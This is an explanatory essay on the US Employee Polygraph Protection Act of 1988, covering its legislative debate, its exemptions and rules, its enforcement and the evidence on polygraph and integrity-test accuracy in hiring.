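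Opponents also argued that the ban was inconsistent, because the House bill let federal, state and local governments test their own employees. Darden and Gunderson reminded the House that it had voted earlier in 1987 for a permanent polygraph program for national defense and another for embassy security. Darden asked why a city could test its employees when a bank could not test a teller. Quayle complained that the Senate bill banned the polygraph as unreliable "except where screening is important."

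Supporters of the ban had several replies. Williams said that the Defense Department limited the number of tests and did not rely on the result alone. Hatch said that federal tests often took one or two days, followed by a detailed investigation, and that he had yet to meet a private employer who did anything similar. The Senate committee pointed out that the Constitution gives government employees some protection that private employees lack. In October 1987, for example, the Texas Supreme Court had ruled that a state agency's polygraph testing violated its employees' right to privacy.

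These are reasons to think that government testing did less harm to the people tested, but they do not make it valid. Some of the ban's supporters accepted this. Representative Visclosky of Indiana said he opposed the devices altogether but did not propose banning their use for national security because he did not think most of the House agreed with him.

### Why standards lost

Representative Matthew Martinez of California, who chaired the House hearings, had asked whether licensing and education requirements could eliminate abuses if the polygraph was "inherently flawed". The answer depends on the flaw, because the Darden-Young rules might have made tests longer, less intrusive and less likely to be the sole basis for a decision about a person, but none of them required evidence that a pre-employment test could identify applicants who would later steal.

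Federal standards also could not change the base rate, the share of people tested who were guilty. Representative Nielson of Utah, a former professor of statistics, warned the House that most of the people who failed a screening test could be innocent. This could happen even if a well-trained examiner followed every rule.

Jeffords doubted that the rules would achieve even their limited aims. An examiner could set aside an hour for a test and still finish early. The rule against relying solely on the result would also have been hard to enforce in hiring, because an employer can nearly always find another reason to prefer a different applicant.

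Jeffords also argued that federal standards might lead to more testing, because employers would take them as government approval of the polygraph. Employers who doubted the machine or worried about lawsuits might feel safer using a federally regulated test. Applicants might find it harder to object to a test that met federal standards. If the standards covered only the examiner's training and conduct, they would make the test seem more valid than anyone had shown it to be.

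Some circumstantial evidence supported this. The Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources noted that testing had grown sharply while states were adding restrictions and regulations. Florida, which licensed examiners, had about 5 percent of the population but, by Young's figures, about 15 percent of the country's polygraph tests.

That does not establish that licensing increased testing. States may have passed licensing laws because testing was already common, and employers in Florida may have had other reasons to test. Bans elsewhere also raised the share of all tests that took place in each state that still allowed them. No one in the debate presented a study of how testing changed after a state introduced licensing, so Jeffords's prediction was plausible but had little evidence to support it. His other argument, that rules for examiners could not make an invalid test valid, did not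 depend on that prediction.

The Senate committee was concerned about seeming to endorse the polygraph. Its bill allowed some tests, so its report stated that the committee did not mean to encourage or endorse them. But employers who never read the report would still have known that the tests were legal.

Markman had pointed out that employers were willing to pay for polygraph tests. Representative Jack Brooks of Texas answered that a test can be useful without being valid, because frightened people confess, and that the rack had been useful in the same way. Employers may also be willing to pay for a test that does more harm than good overall, because they do not suffer most of the harm its mistakes cause.

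### The Senate's ban by type of test

The House bills banned most private testing but exempted particular industries. In 1986 the bill reached the floor with one exemption, for companies handling controlled drugs. Members added exemptions for security staff, public utilities, nursing homes and children's day care centers. Markman asked why armored car companies should be able to test their staff when banks, which attributed 84 percent of their losses to employee theft, could not.

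Senator Christopher Dodd of Connecticut, who supported restrictions, made a similar objection. He saw no empirical way to decide whether a nursing home needed the polygraph more than a nuclear power plant. Exempting one industry also gives others a reason to seek exemptions. Dodd said the prospect of such exemptions had eroded Senate support for the 1986 bill and caused it to fail.

The bill that Kennedy and Hatch introduced in December 1987 avoided this problem by basing its rules on the kind of test. It banned pre-employment and random tests in every industry it covered. An employer could still ask an employee to take a polygraph test during an investigation of a specific loss, if the employee had had access to the missing property and the employer reasonably suspected that the employee was involved. The bill banned other lie detectors, such as voice stress analyzers, even in those investigations.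 The committee said that only the polygraph had some evidence of validity in such investigations, and it defined lie detectors broadly enough to include devices that companies might sell in the future.

The conditions about access and suspicion protected employees from arbitrary testing and raised the base rate of guilt among those tested. Suppose five employees had access to missing cash and one of them took it. At the average rates in the 1983 review's field studies, the test would correctly identify 86 percent of guilty people and wrongly flag 19 percent of innocent ones. An employee who failed would have about a 53 percent chance of being the thief. If the employer gave the same test to job applicants, 5 percent of whom were dishonest, only 19 percent of those who failed would be dishonest.

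A test result that is right about half the time is still a poor reason to fire someone, and the committee's bill required additional evidence before an employer could do so. But the evidence that justified requesting the test could also serve as the additional evidence, and it could include the employee's demeanor. Hatch explained that the bill treated refusing the test the same as failing it. An employer with enough grounds to request a test therefore already had the evidence the bill required to act against an employee who failed or refused it.

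These terms help explain why business groups accepted the bill. According to Kennedy, eight national associations, including those of bankers, railroads, grocers and restaurants, had opposed the House bill but endorsed this one. Unlike the House bill, it let their members test employees after a theft and use any confession that the test produced. Members did not have to call the police first, but they did have to write a statement of the loss and their grounds for suspicion. The Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources thought employers had two plausible arguments for the polygraph, that the threat of a test deters theft and that a test can clear the innocent. It believed the bill preserved both uses.

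Employers gave up most of their tests, since about 85 percent of private testing was pre-employment or random. But the evidence for those tests was the weakest, and the House had already voted twice to ban most private testing, including tests after a theft. An association whose members had no exemption in the House bill therefore had good reason to prefer the Senate bill.

The bill used a form of certification for the tests it allowed. It required examiners to complete training and an internship, carry a bond or insurance, spend at least 90 minutes on each test and give no more than five a day. Hatch said he had drawn heavily on recommendations from the American Polygraph Association, though the association opposed the bill. Unlike under the Darden-Young proposal, Congress would first decide which class of uses had some evidence behind it, and would regulate examiners only within that class.

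Senator Thad Cochran of Mississippi objected even to this limited certification, arguing that the federal government did not license doctors and should not set qualifications for polygraph examiners. The Senate adopted his amendment removing those qualifications but rejected his substitute for the whole bill by 65 votes to 29. The final Act still contains some qualifications for examiners.

The Senate did not keep strictly to its distinction between types of test either. It rejected an exemption for transport companies by 55 votes to 37, but it accepted one for security services after voting 76 to 20 against setting that proposal aside. It also exempted nuclear power plants. The bill it passed on March 3 therefore banned tests by type but also made exceptions by industry, although nobody had produced new evidence that screening worked better on guards or power plant workers than on bank tellers.

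## What the 1988 Act forbids and whom it exempts

Between March and June 1988, House and Senate negotiators merged the two bills. They kept the Senate's exemption for investigations of a specific loss and the House's exemptions for security firms and drug companies. The House approved the merged bill 251 to 120, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *The Nation: House OKs Limits on Lie Detector Tests*. President Reagan signed it on June 27, and it took effect six months later.

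### What employers may not do

The *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* (U.S. Congress, 1988) defines a lie detector by its purpose. The term covers polygraphs, voice stress analyzers and any "similar device", mechanical or electrical, used to form an opinion about a person's honesty. A seller can't avoid the law by renaming a machine, but could still dispute whether newer products, including AI, are "similar".

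The Labor Department enforces the Act under rules published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Application of the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* (1991). These rules exclude drug and alcohol tests, handwriting analysis, and written or oral honesty tests from the ban. Nobody had shown that written tests were more valid than the polygraph, but the Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources chose not to ban them because it had heard few complaints about them, a reason Senator Quayle thought very odd.

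The Act contains four prohibitions. A private employer may not require, request, suggest or cause an employee or applicant to take a lie detector test. It may not use, accept, refer to or ask about the results of one. It may not fire, discipline, refuse to hire or promote, or threaten anyone for refusing a test or because of its result. It may not punish people for filing a complaint, testifying or using their other rights under the Act.

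The ban on suggesting a test closes a gap in the state laws that had let employers "request" one. Because the Act also bans employers from accepting results, an innocent employee under suspicion can't clear their name by taking a test and showing the employer the result, unless an exemption applies. Employees also can't waive the Act's protection, except in a written settlement of a pending complaint or lawsuit.

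The regulations also forbid an employer to connect someone to a machine it doesn't intend to read, leave a polygraph in the room during questioning, or hint that it might use one. Employers therefore can't exploit people's belief in lie detectors to get confessions, as researchers did with the inert machine in the "bogus pipeline" experiments.

The police may still test a suspect after an employer reports a theft. The employer may let the police use its premises or release the employee for the test during working hours, but it may not pay for the test or receive the results.

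### Who may still test

The Act has five main exemptions. The one for drug companies has separate rules for applicants and current staff:

| Exemption | People who may face a test | When | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments as employers | Their own staff and applicants | Any time | None under the Act |
| National security | Certain contractors, consultants and intelligence staff | As part of federal intelligence or counterintelligence work | None under the Act |
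| Investigation of a loss | Current employees | After a specific incident | Access and reasonable suspicion, explained in writing |
| Security firms | Applicants for protective jobs | Before hiring | None |
| Drug companies: hiring | Applicants who would have direct access to controlled drugs | Before hiring | None |
| Drug companies: investigations | Current employees | After a specific theft, or evidence that someone is planning one | Access |

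The Act does not apply to federal, state and local governments when they test their own employees. The national security exemption also lets the federal government test people such as Defense Department consultants and contractors' staff with top secret access, but it does not let the contractors test them. Both exemptions cover any kind of lie detector, while the exemptions for private employers cover only the polygraph.

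Almost any private employer can use the investigation exemption, but only for a loss caused by a specific, intentional act, such as theft, embezzlement or sabotage. Frequent losses of goods from a warehouse do not qualify, even in an unusually bad month, unless the employer finds evidence that someone took particular items. An employer may not use a polygraph to find out whether any theft has happened.

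A security firm qualifies if it earns at least half of its revenue from guards, armored cars or alarm systems and protects certain kinds of places or assets. The Code of Federal Regulations lists power plants, airports and banks among these places, but also public libraries and large enclosed shopping malls. The firm may not test applicants for ordinary cleaning jobs, but it may test an applicant for a billing job that involves reviewing alarm designs, because that person could help someone breach security. It may test current employees only under the investigation exemption.

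The drug exemption covers companies registered with the Drug Enforcement Administration to make, distribute or dispense controlled substances. If a container of Valium disappears, a drugstore may test every employee who had access to it, even if it suspects no one in particular, but for a missing case of cosmetics it must follow the stricter rules that apply to other employers.

### The certification scheme inside the exemptions

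The three exemptions for private employers apply only if the employer and examiner meet a long list of conditions, which amounts to a certification scheme within the ban. The examiner must have a license if the state requires one, and must carry a $50,000 bond or equivalent insurance. The examiner may give no more than five tests a day, and each must last at least 90 minutes. That includes the explanation beforehand and the discussion of the results, so the time on the machine can be much shorter.

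The person tested must receive written notice at least 48 hours before the test, not counting weekends and holidays, though an applicant may agree to as little as 24 hours. The person tested may consult a lawyer before each phase of the test, review every question in writing and stop at any time. The examiner may not ask about religion, politics, race, sexual behavior or unions, and may not test someone whose doctor states in writing that a condition or treatment could cause abnormal responses. The examiner must base any opinion on the charts alone and may not recommend whether to hire or fire the person.

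Some of these conditions could prevent errors. The time limits rule out the 15-minute tests that were common before the ban, and the medical rule excludes some people whose charts might be misleading. But none of the conditions requires evidence that the examiner's method works. The Act sets no maximum error rate, and it lets examiners use the relevant-irrelevant format, which very little research supports.

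The Act does not require examiners to have training unless a state does. In the law review article *The Specific Incident Exemption of the Employee Polygraph Protection Act*, Cullen (1990) counted 32 states with licensing rules. In the other 18, an examiner with a bond and no training could meet the Act's qualifications.

No private employer may dismiss or reject someone on the test result alone. To act against an employee after an investigation, the employer needs additional evidence, which can include the evidence that justified the test. Security and drug companies need only another genuine reason, such as an applicant's education or work experience.

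Cullen argued that this gives applicants no real protection. A company usually doesn't explain why it rejected an applicant, and if the applicant sues, the company can nearly always cite another reason. Applicants who take the tests with the least supporting evidence therefore have the weakest protection against a wrong result.

### Penalties and state laws

An employer that breaks the rules can face a civil penalty of up to $26,262 for each violation, according to the Code of Federal Regulations as of August 2026. The limit in 1988 was $10,000. When setting the penalty, the Labor Department considers the employer's record, the seriousness of the violation and the number of people affected. It can also ask a court to stop the testing.

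Employees and applicants can sue the employer in federal or state court within three years. The court can order the employer to hire, reinstate or promote them and to pay lost wages and benefits, and it can make the losing side pay the winner's legal costs. A worker who sues over a forbidden test has to prove only that the employer broke the Act, not that the result was wrong. This greatly eases the worker's burden of proof, because few people can show that a polygraph result was wrong.

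The employer's liability also matters. Mary Braxton, the Virginia store worker who lost her job after a polygraph session, won a judgment against the polygraph company but never collected it. Under the 1988 Act, she could probably have sued the store.

The Act sets a minimum level of protection that looser state laws can't override. Stricter state laws and union contracts still apply, so an employer in a state that bans all private polygraph testing can't rely on the federal exemptions. Employers other than security and drug companies can no longer avoid a state's ban on testing applicants by sending them to a state without one, because the Act applies there too. An employer might still benefit from moving a test that the investigation exemption allows to a state with looser rules.

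### A shop with missing cash

Suppose a shop's cash registers are often $10 or $20 short at closing time. The owner may not ask anyone to take a polygraph test, because the regulations treat routine shortages as unintentional losses. Then $2,000 disappears from the office safe overnight. This is a specific loss, and the owner has grounds to believe that someone stole the money.

Three employees know the combination, so all three had access. The owner still cannot legally test them, because access shared by several people does not amount to reasonable suspicion. If only one employee had the combination and the owner had ruled out other explanations, such as a break-in, that might be enough for reasonable suspicion.

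The owner then learns that the alarm log shows one of the three, a cashier, entering the shop at 6 a.m., although she said she arrived at 9. The owner may now ask her to take a test, but not the other two. The request must come with a signed statement that describes the theft, her access to the safe and the conflict between her account and the log. A statement that only says money is missing and she could have taken it isn't enough. If she receives the statement at noon on a Friday, the test can't take place before noon on Tuesday.

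During the test, every relevant question must concern the missing $2,000. The examiner may ask whether she ever stole from an earlier employer, but only as a control question, for comparison. If she fails or refuses, the owner may fire her, because the alarm log can serve as the additional evidence. If she failed the test, the owner must first interview her again and give her the examiner's written conclusion, the questions and copies of the full charts. If she confesses, the owner may use the confession and report it to the police.

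Suppose the alarm log made her guilt and innocence equally likely. At the average rates in the 1983 review's field studies, a failed test would raise the chance of guilt to about 82 percent, and a passed test would lower it to about 12 percent. The owner would learn something from either result, but nearly one in five people in her position who failed would be innocent.

The owner could also skip the polygraph and fire the cashier on suspicion. Most private employees without a union contract can lose their jobs for almost any reason, and the Act does not prevent such a firing. But it bars the owner from testing applicants for the cashier's old job.

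### Whether the exemptions follow the evidence

The investigation exemption fits the accuracy research best. It limits testing to known events, the only use for which the 1983 review found reasonable evidence of accuracy, and its suspicion requirement raises the share of tested employees who are guilty. But much of that evidence comes from studies of the control question technique, which the Act doesn't require, and from field studies that probably overstated accuracy.

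Cullen wanted courts to read this exemption broadly, because employers who could not test might fire everyone they suspected. If employers suspected 1,000 people, half of them innocent, and fired them all, 500 innocent people would lose their jobs. If employers tested first, about 95 of those 500 would fail at the 1983 field averages, so testing could save about 400 innocent people's jobs.

This is a serious argument, but it depends on what employers would do without the test. If they would keep investigating and fire nobody without better evidence, the test could instead add as many as 95 wrongful dismissals.

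The drug companies' exemption for investigations fits the evidence less well because it doesn't require suspicion. If 20 employees had access to a stolen container and one took it, testing all 20 would flag between three and four innocent people on average, and only about 19 percent of those who failed would be guilty. If a shop owner had to narrow the list to two suspects before testing, that figure would be about 82 percent.

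The exemptions for hiring security guards and drug company staff have no such support. Both allow screening, which Congress banned elsewhere because there was almost no evidence for it. The drug distributor McKesson told the Los Angeles Times, in *House Acts to Restrict Use of Lie Tests by Employers*, that it screened out 25 percent of applicants after lie detector tests. That figure shows how much McKesson relied on the polygraph, but not whether it rejected the right people. If its tests were as accurate as those in the field studies, and it rejected only people who failed, about 70 percent of the rejected applicants were honest.

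Government screening has the same problem, often with even lower base rates. The reasons given for exempting it don't concern whether the polygraph works better on government employees. The Senate committee argued that public employees had constitutional protection and that federal agencies investigated further before acting on a result. Cullen adds that the committees behind the bills lacked authority over public employers and intelligence work, and left those policies to the committees that had it.

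Higher stakes are the best argument for the security and drug exemptions. A dishonest guard at a nuclear plant could do far more damage than a dishonest shop assistant, so it may be worth rejecting many honest applicants to keep one dangerous person out. But high stakes do not make a test more accurate, and if saboteurs are as rare as spies, nearly everyone who fails will be honest.

The exemptions also do not consistently depend on what is at stake. A security firm may test applicants who will guard a power plant, but a utility hiring its own guards for the same plant may not test them. The firm may also test applicants who will guard a shopping mall. The Senate had voted for a separate exemption for nuclear plants, but the final Act does not include one.

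Lobbying probably influenced which industries were exempted, but it can't fully explain the choices. Banks also wanted an exemption and had large losses from employee theft, yet the House voted 237 to 184 against exempting them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The House: Lie Detector Tests*. Of the five industries that the House exempted in 1986, the final law exempted only security and drug companies. It left out utilities, nursing homes and day care centers, even though they could also argue that dishonest staff would endanger the public.

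The need to pass the bill better explains the security and drug exemptions. The House had already accepted both, and the Senate had voted to exempt security firms, so removing them would have reopened a settled argument. Quayle had asked why the polygraph was reliable enough for defense contractors but not for airport security services or drug wholesalers. Congress could have narrowed the government's exemptions, but it exempted the other two groups as well.

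The vote count is weaker evidence that these concessions won support. The final bill received 68 percent of the votes cast in the House, enough to override a veto, up from 62 percent in November 1987. But the November bill already exempted both industries, and the share rose only because fewer members voted against the bill; the number of votes in favor fell from 254 to 251. The main change since November was the new exemption for investigations, which was available to employers in every industry and had the best supporting evidence.

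## What happened after the ban

The closest thing to an official count of private polygraph tests since 1988 is the Labor Department's estimate of how many people will respond to the record-keeping and notice requirements in its polygraph rules. Federal agencies must make such estimates. In a 2002 notice, the Employment Standards Administration, then a branch of the department, put the figure at 328,000. In 2023 the department put it at 164,000, exactly half. The 2002 notice covered individuals as well as businesses, so it may have counted the employer and the test taker separately. If so, officials may have reused one old estimate for two decades.

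If each of the 164,000 respondents represents one test, private employers now give about 8 percent of the two million tests a year they gave before the ban. That would also be well below the roughly 300,000 that used to follow a specific incident, which the Act still allows under strict conditions. The estimate is too rough to show how far testing fell. Chris Gugas, who owned a polygraph firm in Los Angeles, said that at least 40 companies that tested job applicants had gone out of business, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lie Detector Firm Loses Court Test*. Gugas was campaigning against the Act and had reason to stress the damage. A judge dismissed his lawsuit because the Act regulates employers, not examiners, so his firm lacked standing.

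A Wired article reposted on the Interesting People mailing list gives a much larger figure. It estimates that Americans take 2.5 million polygraph tests a year, in an industry worth $2 billion. If that is right, there is more testing now than before the ban, and governments must account for most of it. But by Representative Williams's figures, governments gave only about 40,000 tests a year in the mid-1980s, so their testing would have had to grow more than fiftyfold. Dividing $2 billion by 2.5 million tests gives $800 a test, close to the "$700 or more" that the article quotes, so one estimate may have been calculated from the other.

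### Cases and lawsuits

The Labor Department still enforces the Act. In 2019 it announced that a judge had ordered a medical clinic in Phoenix to pay $15,000 for asking five employees to take polygraph tests. The clinic had continuing cash shortages, which do not count as a specific incident under the Act, and it had no reasonable suspicion of any of the five. The department also reported that a kitchen and bath company in Phoenix paid $15,000 in penalties and another $15,000 in lost wages for asking one employee to take a test. For a small firm, these sums are large compared with what a polygraph test could save it.

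It is harder to tell how common such cases are. The Wage and Hour Division's *Wage and Hour Maintains High Enforcement Levels in Fiscal Year 2004* reports 37,842 completed cases under all the laws the division enforces but gives no separate figure for the polygraph. The division imposed nearly $9 million in penalties that year, about $7.7 million of it for wage and child labor violations, so penalties under all its other laws, including the 1988 Act, came to at most about $1.3 million. Researchers could get a better estimate from the department's enforcement database, which holds records of individual cases, although the division warns that one investigation often involves several laws.

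Lawsuits were rare too, at least at first. *Polygraph case*, a court opinion posted online, quotes a 1997 complaint by a federal court in Iowa that only a handful of federal cases had dealt with claims under the Act. Employers might have obeyed the law, which is simple for most of them because the Act bars them from testing at all, or workers might not have known their rights, as the Senate committee had found under the state laws.

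### The missing study of theft

Gugas predicted that employee theft would soar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lie Detector Expert Bemoans Act of Congress*. No published study appears to have isolated the Act's effect on theft, hiring or wages.

One obstacle is that nobody had good figures on theft to begin with. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990), which the American Polygraph Association (1990) reprinted in its journal, quotes a researcher's view that businesses had no reliable statistics on it. In the most thorough survey, of more than 9,000 workers, 35 percent of retail employees admitted to some kind of theft, but this included misusing the staff discount, which 29 percent admitted to. Only 7 percent admitted to taking merchandise. Time's article on the ban, *Honestly, Can We Trust You?*, put losses from employee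 theft at up to $40 billion a year. The Office traced a figure of that size to a 1977 estimate covering 11 kinds of crime, including vandalism and bribery, of which employee pilferage made up at most a quarter.

The Act also took effect everywhere on the same day, so a rise or fall in theft after 1988 could have had many other causes. The best available comparison is between states. Twelve states and the District of Columbia already barred most private employers from requiring or requesting tests, so the federal ban changed less there than in the nine states with no polygraph law. If polygraph screening prevented theft, losses should have risen more in those nine states after 1988. To check this, a researcher would need each store's inventory losses for several years before and after the ban, and records of which chains had used the polygraph. Retailers and their insurers may once have had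 such data.

If screening worked as well as the tests in the 1983 review's field studies, the ban should have caused a large increase in dishonest hires. At the average rates in those studies, if 5 percent of applicants are dishonest and an employer hires only those who clearly pass, less than 1 percent of its hires will be dishonest. After the ban, the share would return to 5 percent. Shops replace their staff quickly, so a chain that had relied on the polygraph would have seen most of that increase within a few years. A much smaller increase would suggest that screening was less accurate than in the studies, or that employers had found another method that worked.

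The 1987 claim that states with bans had no more theft than others is a weak substitute for this comparison, because it compares states at one time instead of showing whether losses changed after a state passed its law. State bans also didn't stop all testing. If employers in Maryland were still getting their applicants tested, similar losses in Maryland and Virginia are little evidence of what happens without the polygraph. At most, the claim is evidence against predictions of a large rise in theft.

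### Written honesty tests

Many employers replaced the polygraph with written integrity tests. These had existed since the 1920s, but the ban boosted their development and marketing, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. Some include direct questions about dishonesty, such as "do you think it is stealing to take small items home from work?" Others disguise their purpose with questions about how often applicants blush or whether they make their beds. By 1990 some 6,000 organizations were giving up to five million tests a year, according to FindLaw. Its figures may be high, since the same article puts polygraph tests by employers at four million a year, double the usual estimate. Even so, written tests probably reached more applicants than the polygraph ever had, since only about 1.4 million of the estimated two million polygraph tests a year were for hiring.

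The House Committee on Education and Labor, which had handled the polygraph bill, asked the Office of Technology Assessment whether these tests could predict dishonest behavior. The Office concluded that there was not enough research to show that they could. Most of the research came from the companies that sold the tests, and independent researchers had not repeated it.

The most useful studies gave the written test to applicants, hired all of them and recorded who was later caught stealing. No study of polygraph screening used this design. In the written-test studies, only 2 to 10 percent of all employees were caught, so if a company had failed people at random, 90 to 98 percent of them would never have been caught. Of the people who actually failed the test, 73 to 97 percent were never caught. The worst results are therefore about what chance would produce, while in the best ones the people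 who failed were clearly more likely to be caught stealing.

Publishers objected that most theft goes undetected, so some of those apparently honest people were probably thieves. That is reasonable, but some of the people who passed were probably undetected thieves too, which leaves the publishers without a way to show that their tests work. They therefore turned to broader measures of misconduct, such as absence, lateness and dismissal. In most studies of this kind, the correlation between test scores and later misconduct was below 0.35.

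In *Integrity Testing*, Jones, Arnold and Harris (1990) replied that the Office's review could mislead businesses and state legislatures about the proper role of these tests. *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1993) gave the tests much stronger support, combining 665 results and estimating a correlation of 0.41 between test scores and supervisors' ratings of job performance. In studies that did not rely on employees' own admissions, the tests predicted disruptive behavior in general better than they predicted theft.

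Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) reached a less favorable conclusion in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*. They applied stricter standards to 104 studies and found a correlation of only 0.15 with job performance and an average of 0.32 with misconduct. The correlation with misconduct was 0.42 when employees reported their own behavior, but 0.15 when the information came from other people or company records. Someone who admits to bad behavior on a hiring test may also be more willing to admit it in a survey, so the lower figure is the safer guide to what an employer would gain.

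If half of all employees misbehave and half of all applicants fail the test, a correlation of 0.15 means that about 57 percent of those who fail would misbehave, compared with about 43 percent of those who pass. A large retailer might find that difference worth a few dollars per applicant, but it is a poor basis for judging any one person.

For hiring, the ban largely replaced one weak test with another. The replacement has better evidence behind it, because researchers have at least compared scores with later conduct, and it doesn't involve an interrogation. But it may turn away more honest people. The Office found that 30 to 60 percent of test takers fall below the passing score. If employers gave five million tests a year, that would be 1.5 million to 3 million failures, several times the estimates of how many honest people failed the polygraph. Many of those who fail are honest, although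 failing doesn't always keep someone from getting a job.

The Office also noticed that if a written test gives consistent results, an honest applicant whom it misjudges will probably be misjudged at every shop that uses it, whereas a second interviewer may not repeat the first one's mistake. A reformed thief also cannot honestly improve the score, because the true answer to "did you ever steal?" never changes.

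The Office asked Congress to consider whether specific tests should need approval, and who should have to prove that they work. Congress left both questions open, but a few states limited the tests. Rhode Island, for example, doesn't let employers use them as the primary basis for a hiring decision. A newer substitute is software that analyzes applicants' voices, words and faces in video interviews. Hinkle (2021) argues in *The Modern Law Detector* that this software already violates the 1988 Act.

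### The Energy Department's program

While private employers were giving up the polygraph, parts of the federal government were adopting it. The Department of Energy had never used it to screen staff before 1999. It started after intelligence suggested that China had stolen secrets from the department's weapons laboratories. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* follows the program's changing size:

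| Date | Decision | Employees covered |
|---|---|---|
| March 1999 | The department starts screening staff in high-risk programs | About 800 |
| August 1999 | The department proposes adding contractors with access to its most sensitive material | 3,000 |
| Fall 1999 | Congress orders a wider program | 13,000 |
| December 1999 | Energy Secretary Bill Richardson says a smaller program would be enough | 800 |
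| 2000 | Congress adds staff with access to sensitive intelligence | Later estimate: more than 20,000 |
| October 2006 | The department ends screening without a specific cause | 2,000 to 2,500 |

Most of the pressure to expand the program came from Congress, which had banned the same kind of screening in private companies a decade earlier. Scientists at the laboratories objected throughout. In 2001 Congress told the department to redesign the program in light of a coming review by the National Research Council. The review, published in 2003, found that polygraph screening was not accurate enough to rely on. The department first proposed keeping the program much as it was. It changed its plan after members of Congress complained, and issued the final rule more than three years after the review.

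The 2006 rule moved the department closer to what the evidence supported. Staff could be tested if an evaluation found signs of, for example, unreported contact with a foreign power, or if the department was investigating a specific incident. These conditions raise the base rate, much as the suspicion requirement does for private employers. But the department also counted selection for a random evaluation as a "specific cause", and random tests are still screening. It also kept tests for staff assigned to work with agencies that required them.

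The smaller program made fewer mistakes. If a test wrongly flags 16 percent of loyal staff, as in the Council's example, screening 20,000 people would produce about 3,200 false positives, and screening 2,250 would produce about 360. But when an agency picks people at random, running fewer tests also reduces the number of spies it can catch, and someone who fails is no more likely to be a spy. Testing works better only when the agency has real grounds to suspect the people it tests.

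### Police recruits, border agents and leaks

The ban never applied to police hiring. A 2007 federal survey cited by Wired found that around three-quarters of urban police and sheriff's departments used the polygraph on applicants. Wired also obtained records of 5,746 tests that the Washington State Patrol gave to potential recruits between 2011 and 2017. One examiner failed fewer than 20 percent of candidates, while others failed more than half. Unless the patrol sent very different candidates to different examiners, a candidate's chance of passing depended heavily on which examiner gave the test.

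Failure rates also vary between agencies. A 2010 law required Customs and Border Protection to test everyone who applied for a law enforcement job there, because Congress feared that drug cartels were placing people in the agency. In January 2017 the Associated Press reported that about two-thirds of these applicants failed, compared with an average of 28 percent at eight other law enforcement agencies. The border agency may have attracted worse applicants, or its examiners may have been quicker to fail people. Without an independent check on who was lying, the failure rates can't show which explanation is right.

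The border agency did get useful admissions. But its inspector general found in 2017 that the agency had spent about $5 million on more than 2,300 tests of applicants who had admitted serious wrongdoing before the test. In those cases, the interviewer had learned enough to reject the applicant without the polygraph chart.

Governments have also used the polygraph on their own officials to find out who talks to the press. In 2009 the outgoing George W. Bush administration issued a legal opinion that an old presidential memorandum limiting polygraph tests no longer bound federal agencies. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security was testing employees to find leakers, and the Defense Department announced a leak investigation that could include polygraphs. That July the New York Times reported that the FBI had asked senior staff during polygraph tests whether they had said anything negative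 about its director, Kash Patel. In October the Washington Post reported that the Pentagon planned random tests under a policy covering more than 5,000 people.

Some of these tests may have reasonable support. If a newspaper prints a document that only six people had seen, an examiner can ask each of them about a known event, and at least one may well be guilty. Asking thousands of people at random whether they have ever spoken to a journalist is screening, where the questions are vague and few of the people tested are guilty. It may still scare people out of talking to journalists, which could be what the officials want.

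### What happened when laws removed other hiring information

Economists have found that some other limits on what employers may learn hurt the people they were supposed to help. The best-known example is "ban the box", a rule that stops employers from asking about criminal records on the application form. For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after such rules took effect. The applications were similar except for details such as criminal record and race, which was signaled by the applicant's name. Among employers that had to remove the question, white applicants got 7 percent more callbacks than Black applicants before the rules took effect and 43 percent more afterward.

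The likely explanation is that employers who could no longer see applicants' records used race to guess who had one. Black applicants without a record could no longer show that they had none. In *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, Doleac and Hansen (2020) looked for the same effect in national employment data. They compared places that adopted the rule at different times and found that it reduced employment among young Black men without college degrees by 3.4 percentage points.

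That second result is less secure than it seemed. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (Burton and Wasser, 2024) corrected errors in the recorded dates and coverage of the laws. The estimate held up in one national survey, but a larger survey showed no clear effect. *Does Banning the Box Help Ex-Offenders Get Jobs?* (Rose, 2021) followed people with criminal records around Seattle and found that the city's law made little difference to their employment or earnings. The experiment remains good evidence that employers' callbacks changed, but not every callback leads to a job.

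Bans on credit checks had mixed results. *No More Credit Score* (Clifford and Shoag, 2016) found that state bans raised employment in neighborhoods with the lowest credit scores. But employers also began asking for more education and experience, and Black workers ended up relatively worse off. *Deleting a Signal* (Bartik and Nelson, 2019) estimated that the bans lowered Black job seekers' job-finding rate by about 3 percentage points. The paper's explanation is that employers' other screening methods, such as interviews, were less accurate for Black applicants, so losing the credit report hurt them more.

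Drug testing is the opposite case, because some states passed laws that encouraged it. Wozniak (2015), in *Discrimination and the Effects of Drug Testing on Black Employment*, compared those states with others over time. In industries that used drug tests, Black employment rose by 7 to 30 percent. Employers had apparently overestimated drug use among Black applicants, who could now use a test to show that they were drug-free.

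Something similar happened when a national retailer introduced a computerized personality test in its 1,363 stores. Autor and Scarborough (2008) found in *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* that workers hired with the test typically stayed at least 10 percent longer. Minority applicants scored lower on average, yet the stores hired as many of them as before.

### Why a useless test is different

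Each of these tools gave employers some real information. To see why that matters, suppose an employer will hire people only if the risk that they steal is 12 percent or less. It correctly believes that 10 percent of applicants from group A and 20 percent from group B would steal. Without a test, it hires only from group A.

If the employer has a test that flags 80 percent of thieves and 20 percent of honest people, the risk among members of group B who pass is about 6 percent, so the employer hires them. Banning the test would shut out the honest majority of group B.

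If a test flags 20 percent of people whether or not they are thieves, passing it doesn't help members of group B, whose risk of stealing is still 20 percent. Banning such a test doesn't increase theft. An employer who understands that the test is uninformative already ignores the result, so the ban only saves the price of the test. An employer who had been rejecting everyone who failed also stops turning away a fifth of its applicants for no reason.

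But this argument assumes that the employer knows the test is useless. An employer that wrongly trusts the test will hire members of group B who pass, despite its suspicion of the group, and group B will lose those jobs if the test is banned. That is a loss to the group even though those who passed were only lucky and hiring them made the employer no safer.

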